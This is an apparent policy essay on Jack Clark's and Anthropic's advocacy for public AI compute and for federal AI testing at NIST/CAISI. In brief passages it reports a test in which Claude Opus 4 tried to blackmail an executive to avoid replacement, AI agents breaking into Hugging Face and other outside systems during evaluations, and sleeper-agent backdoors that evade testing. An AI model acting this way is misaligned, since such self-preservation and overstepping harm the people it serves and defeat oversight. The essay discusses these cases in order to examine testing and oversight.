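The NAIRR could get more from its small supply of compute by concentrating it. Interconnects argued that it should first support research on language models themselves, so that the public understands the technology behind the AI boom, and leave large models for weather and the hard sciences until later. Clark's examples of farms, ports and hospitals would spread the compute much more widely. The pilot also spreads it widely, with users in every state. That breadth probably helps the NAIRR in Congress, but it makes a large experiment less likely.

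The US government could also spend more. Clark cited Britain's £300 million commitment to its own AI research resource, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's call for Canada to spend a billion Canadian dollars on a large public AI system. The European Union's shared supercomputing programme has a budget of about €7 billion for 2021 to 2027, and its researchers use the machines for free. Lambert had heard that the US government could find a few billion dollars for AI resources without a major new effort. Sums like these would transform the NAIRR, but Meta's chips alone were worth more than any of them. Clark's 2022 position, that academics should stay close enough to the frontier to check the companies' work, is easier to defend than the goal of matching industry.

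The speed of delivery matters as well. The operations centre arrived more than five and a half years after Congress ordered the study of the NAIRR. Over a similar period, the cost of a leading model rose from a few million dollars to perhaps a billion, by Clark's figures and forecasts. Lambert warned in 2024 that a NAIRR delayed by five years might no longer serve its purpose.

### Who benefits from the money?

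Public compute could enrich the companies it was meant to counterbalance. If the government mainly bought chips for training models, Lambert expected most of the money to go to Nvidia and most of the expertise to a few people. NAIAC gave a similar warning about concentration in 2023, and Clark himself had advised the UK taskforce to rent computers from commercial cloud providers.

This problem can't be fully solved, since anyone who wants advanced AI chips must buy or rent them from a small number of firms. But the government can limit it by making better use of machines it already owns. Lambert thought the NAIRR's biggest fault was largely leaving out the Department of Energy, the agency with the most experience running very large computers. The pilot does include some of the department's machines, as Nagar and Eaves noted, so the fault is partly in who is in charge.

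The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* also proposed to make compute easier to buy. Cloud companies often demand long contracts that universities can't afford. The plan suggested markets like those for commodities, where a buyer can pay for immediate use or fix a price for later. A university could then rent a large cluster for a few weeks. It would still need the money, which would go to cloud companies.

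Donated credits cost taxpayers little, but the companies can decide how much to give and when to stop, and researchers who learn on their products may go on to buy them. Anthropic is one of these donors. Clark told the House that the company was among the pilot's 25 non-governmental partners and had endorsed the CREATE AI Act.

Anthropic sells access to models rather than chips, and Clark wanted the NAIRR to broker that access. The company could gain future customers and free research on its products. His other proposals fit its interests less well. Universities with powerful computers of their own would compete with Anthropic for staff, and their researchers could examine the industry's claims without asking permission. A NAIRR made up mostly of donated credits would therefore suit the company better than the one Clark described.

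After 2024 Clark and Anthropic seem to have put much more effort into asking for government testing than for university compute. There is little sign that Anthropic kept pushing for the programme, though one might expect it to have done so if commercial advantage had been the main motive. Its submission to the White House in March 2025 requested computing infrastructure for government evaluators but did not mention the NAIRR, and neither did Clark's congressional testimony that June or his written answers in September. When the Action Plan kept the pilot in July 2025, Anthropic said it had "long supported the NAIRR" and was proud to be a partner. Anthropic is not among the supporters Senator Heinrich's office named for the 2026 Senate bill, or among the endorsers in the House Science Committee's *H.R. 2385, CREATE AI Act* (2026). Both lists are short, and Anthropic's absence from them doesn't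 show that it has changed its mind.

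## What has he asked of NIST and the federal AI testing centre, and what happened?

By April 2023, Anthropic was asking Congress to fund better government AI testing, seven months before the United States had a federal centre for it. Clark later made the request in Congress himself.

### The 2023 memo

In *Strengthening U.S. AI Innovation Through an Ambitious Investment in NIST*, Anthropic (2023) asked for $15 million more for NIST than in fiscal 2023 and 22 more AI positions, which would have doubled the agency's AI staff. It cited the 2021 paper by Whittlestone and Clark in arguing that the government's ability to assess AI had fallen behind. The memo names no author, so the figures are best attributed to Anthropic rather than Clark.

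Anthropic compared what NIST requested for AI each year with what it received. Congress had last met a request in full, for staff or money, in the fiscal 2020 budget. The number of AI staff had barely changed since the start of 2022. NIST had also begun to request smaller increases for AI, from $25 million in fiscal 2021 to $5 million in fiscal 2024. Anthropic therefore urged Congress to triple the increase NIST had requested. These figures are approximate because NIST's budget documents sometimes combine AI with other programmes.

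It is unclear how much of this Congress provided for fiscal 2024, but the testing centre's later budget suggests that Congress was not generous. The centre's whole budget is $10 million a year, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. That is less than the increase Anthropic had wanted for NIST.

Anthropic also proposed a testbed for large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots. NIST would run it centrally, as it did for facial recognition, and participation would be voluntary. Developers could use it to find dangerous behaviour before releasing a model and to compare the model with the best available. In July 2026, NIST launched a similar platform, which uses exclusive data to grade models in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*).

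### The 2024 testing agreement

In August 2024 Anthropic signed a memorandum of understanding that lets the US AI Safety Institute test its models for dangerous capabilities before and after release. In *Testimony of Jack Clark*, Clark (2025) told a House committee on competition with China that the agreement benefits both sides, because Anthropic can consult government specialists in security threats and officials get an early look at the most advanced models.

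Clark stressed that the agreement is voluntary and that Anthropic "retains full autonomy over when and whether to release AI systems". Anthropic could therefore release a model even if the institute found a serious danger in it. He also noted that Anthropic had kept releasing some of the world's most capable models while NIST tested them, so testing need not slow a company down.

The agreement lets officials see more than a customer can, which was the limit the 2021 paper had set, though it arguably fits the paper's exception for security threats. By 2026 CAISI also had testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Privileged access had become the usual way for the US government to examine a frontier model.

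### What Clark asked for in 2025

Clark testified on 25 June 2025, the same month Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the institute as CAISI. Clark welcomed the news that CAISI would keep the voluntary agreements and evaluate Chinese as well as American models.

He wanted CAISI to test for unintended behaviour as well as misuse. As an example, he described an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude Opus 4 act as an assistant at a fictional company. The model had access to emails implying that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. In some runs, Claude tried to blackmail the executive.

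Members of the committee then sent Clark written questions. In his September answers, Clark (2025), in *Questions for the Record*, made four more specific requests:

- Congress should authorise CAISI permanently. Lutnick had changed its name and mission without a new law, and a later secretary could presumably do so again.
- CAISI should have an interdisciplinary staff who understand both AI and national security. Clark acknowledged that Anthropic knew much less about national security than the government did.
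- Evaluators should have more access to classified computers, both in the cloud and on government premises. They could then test powerful models thoroughly without revealing their methods.
- The tests should be confidential, so that developers can't prepare their models for the questions.

Clark did not say how much any of this would cost.

### What the DeepSeek tests add

Clark used the Chinese company DeepSeek to show why confidential tests matter. In May 2025 it updated its R1 model, and some public evaluations suggested that the new version was close to the best American models. Anthropic ran its own tests of capabilities relevant to national security and concluded that R1 was about six months behind.

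| Anthropic's test | Updated R1 | Claude 4 models |
|---|---|---|
| Median speed-up in training another AI model | 8.5% | 200% (Opus 4) |
| Total score on biological risk tests, out of 100 | About 22 | Over 80 (Sonnet 4) |
| Dangerous questions refused, out of 24 | 4 | 12 and 13 |

R1 was less capable than Claude in these areas, but it refused far fewer dangerous requests. A high score on a public mathematics test would not show either of these facts. Clark told the committee that the R1 models did not create materially new national security risks. He thought the government should take notice if a foreign model ever beat the American ones on tests in these areas.

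Anthropic was evaluating a competitor with tests that outsiders could not inspect, and Clark presented the results while asking for tighter controls on chip exports to China. That is a good reason for the government to run its own tests. In April 2026, CAISI evaluated DeepSeek's later V4 Pro model and found it about eight months behind the leading American models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. The result doesn't confirm Anthropic's figure for R1, but it comes from an agency that doesn't compete with DeepSeek.

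### The centre's troubles in 2026

CAISI had a strong technical staff, including Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, as head of AI safety. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, the Miami Herald reported. A loan from a federal technology fund brought its funding for the year to about $15 million. Britain's AI Security Institute, which grew out of the taskforce Clark had advised, had almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff, according to Transformer.

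CAISI also lost two directors. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since served as acting director.

On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order setting up voluntary government vetting of the most advanced models before release. The order told the Treasury Secretary and the heads of two security agencies, the NSA and CISA, to develop classified tests of hacking ability. The NSA's director would decide when to share the results with developers and researchers, according to the Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026). A week later, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the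 government carried out the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked the White House to let CAISI publish as much as possible, because its findings helped researchers and warned businesses about unsafe Chinese models.

The Associated Press overstated the case when it wrote in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research. NIST (2026) published an assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on 17 July. Six days later it released the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on another Chinese model. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models. The assessment appeared four days before the developer's planned deadline for making Kimi K3 available for anyone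 to download. Clark had asked for this sort of rapid testing in 2025.

However, all the new model assessments that NIST has listed since June are of Chinese models. CAISI has better access to American models, but it now tells the public less about them. Clark wanted evaluators to keep their questions secret so that developers couldn't train for the test, but if the results are secret too, nobody outside government can use them. The administration may have good security reasons to withhold some details, but the Kimi K3 assessment reported scores even though it drew partly on private tests.

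### The export controls on Anthropic's models

On Friday 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, "whether inside or outside the United States", from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. To be sure of complying, Anthropic shut off both for every customer, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic had released Fable 5 widely only that week, and had already restricted Mythos 5, the more powerful model, because of fears about hacking.

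Anthropic called the order a "misunderstanding" and complained that the government had not specified its security concerns. It did not object to the government having such a power, but it wanted a "statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", as ABC News reported in *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026).

CAISI was part of the Commerce Department, which issued the order, and it seems to have tested the model days earlier. Transformer reported that CAISI's findings had little influence, and described a contest among people close to the President, including former AI adviser David Sacks, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles. CAISI became more involved the following Monday, when Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials. Bessent and Wiles then pressed the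 Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access. By September Anthropic had released a newer model, Mythos 5.1, to a group of American organisations.

The government had some of the expertise Clark wanted, but officials made the decision largely without using it. Whittlestone and Clark had warned in 2021 that a measurement body might have too little contact with decision-makers. A bigger budget or better tests would not have solved that problem.

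### The August framework and the request about Britain

The White House completed its voluntary testing framework by the August deadline, according to Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (2026). The framework covers tests of whether frontier models can carry out cyberattacks. Many details were confidential, according to Tucker's *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (2026), and the White House still had not published the framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Without the text, outsiders can't tell how demanding the tests are or what is supposed to happen when a model does badly.

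That month the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them, because it wanted to secure American systems first. Anthropic appeared to comply and did not give the institute Mythos 5.1, according to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*.

The government understandably wants to fix its own systems before others learn how to attack them, but the request delays testing by the British institute, which is better funded than CAISI. When Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5, it listed several vulnerabilities that the British institute had found and none that CAISI had. OpenAI did the same for GPT-5.6, according to Transformer.

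### Who the centre answers to

On 29 September Trump ordered the government to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). CAISI became CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

The administration later planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the President's science and technology director, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A White House official blamed the move on poor coordination with the Commerce Department. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office.

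### Who investigated the Hugging Face break-in?

During a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent research group, investigated and published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* in August.

It is unclear whether CAISI took part. NIST says the centre has since published guidance on preparing for and responding to incidents during training and evaluation.

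Anthropic had similar failures. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), it examined four cases in which its own Claude models had broken into real outside systems during tests. METR's work shows that a government doesn't have to conduct every investigation itself, but without a law requiring cooperation, an outside investigator depends on what the company agrees to share.

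### Does voluntary testing leave the government dependent?

The centre can test an unreleased American model only if the developer allows it, and no company has to act on the results. Its evaluators therefore depend on companies' goodwill, much as university researchers do.

Clark's argument that both sides benefit partly answers this concern, since companies want the government's knowledge of security threats and so have a reason to keep cooperating. Britain's institute also relies on voluntary access, and it has found many flaws that companies then disclosed. CAISI can also test publicly downloadable models without anyone's permission.

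But the episode with Britain shows how easily voluntary access can end. The British institute had no right to Mythos 5.1, and a request from another government was apparently enough for Anthropic to withhold it. A company could also withhold a model for commercial reasons.

Clark's testimony also shows that some hidden risks are hard to find by testing. He cited Anthropic's research on "sleeper agents", models that behave well until a particular trigger sets off hidden behaviour, and concluded that this difficulty "underscores a need for trust in AI model developers". This is an odd conclusion from someone who wants governments to rely less on companies' word. If tests can miss a danger, a government also needs to know how the company trained the model and what went wrong during training. The 2024 agreement, as Clark described it, does not oblige Anthropic to disclose that.

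### Could politicians steer a stronger centre?

Critics told the Associated Press that the administration might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Burns's removal, the publishing pause and the informal reporting to the White House all suggest that it could. If the centre had more money and prestige, a politically convenient finding from it would also be more persuasive.

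Others told the agency that closer ties to the President could bring the centre more prominence and funding. This is plausible, given how little influence CAISI had in June. But that influence would depend on the President's favour, which would give staff more reason to avoid findings he disliked.

Permanent authorisation, which Clark has requested, would be a better safeguard. The House Science Committee approved the AI Security and Innovation Act, which would put the centre into law, on 25 June 2026, Roll Call reported. According to Transformer, the bill would also raise the centre's authorised funding to $20 million and order a study of whether to move it out of NIST. Like the CREATE AI Act, the bill will lapse if the current Congress doesn't pass it.

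A law would make the centre harder to abolish. To protect its findings, Congress would also have to limit the reasons for dismissing a director and require the centre to publish results, with exceptions for real security risks. Clark asked for neither in his written answers. Political independence isn't enough, as Burns's appointment shows. Burns had recently worked for Anthropic and would have overseen tests of its models, which would have strengthened the charge of regulatory capture.

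But keeping the centre weak would not have kept politics out. The administration imposed the export controls without needing CAISI's support, and the public had no independent findings to judge the decision by.

### From voluntary tests to binding rules

When Clark renewed his call for robust regulation in October 2026, the administration was still relying on voluntary measures. In September, Trump had asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing", according to ABC News. Sixteen months earlier, Clark had assured Congress that government testing left Anthropic free to release what it liked. Under binding rules of the kind Anthropic described in June, the government could block a release, but it would have to follow a process set by law and give technical reasons.
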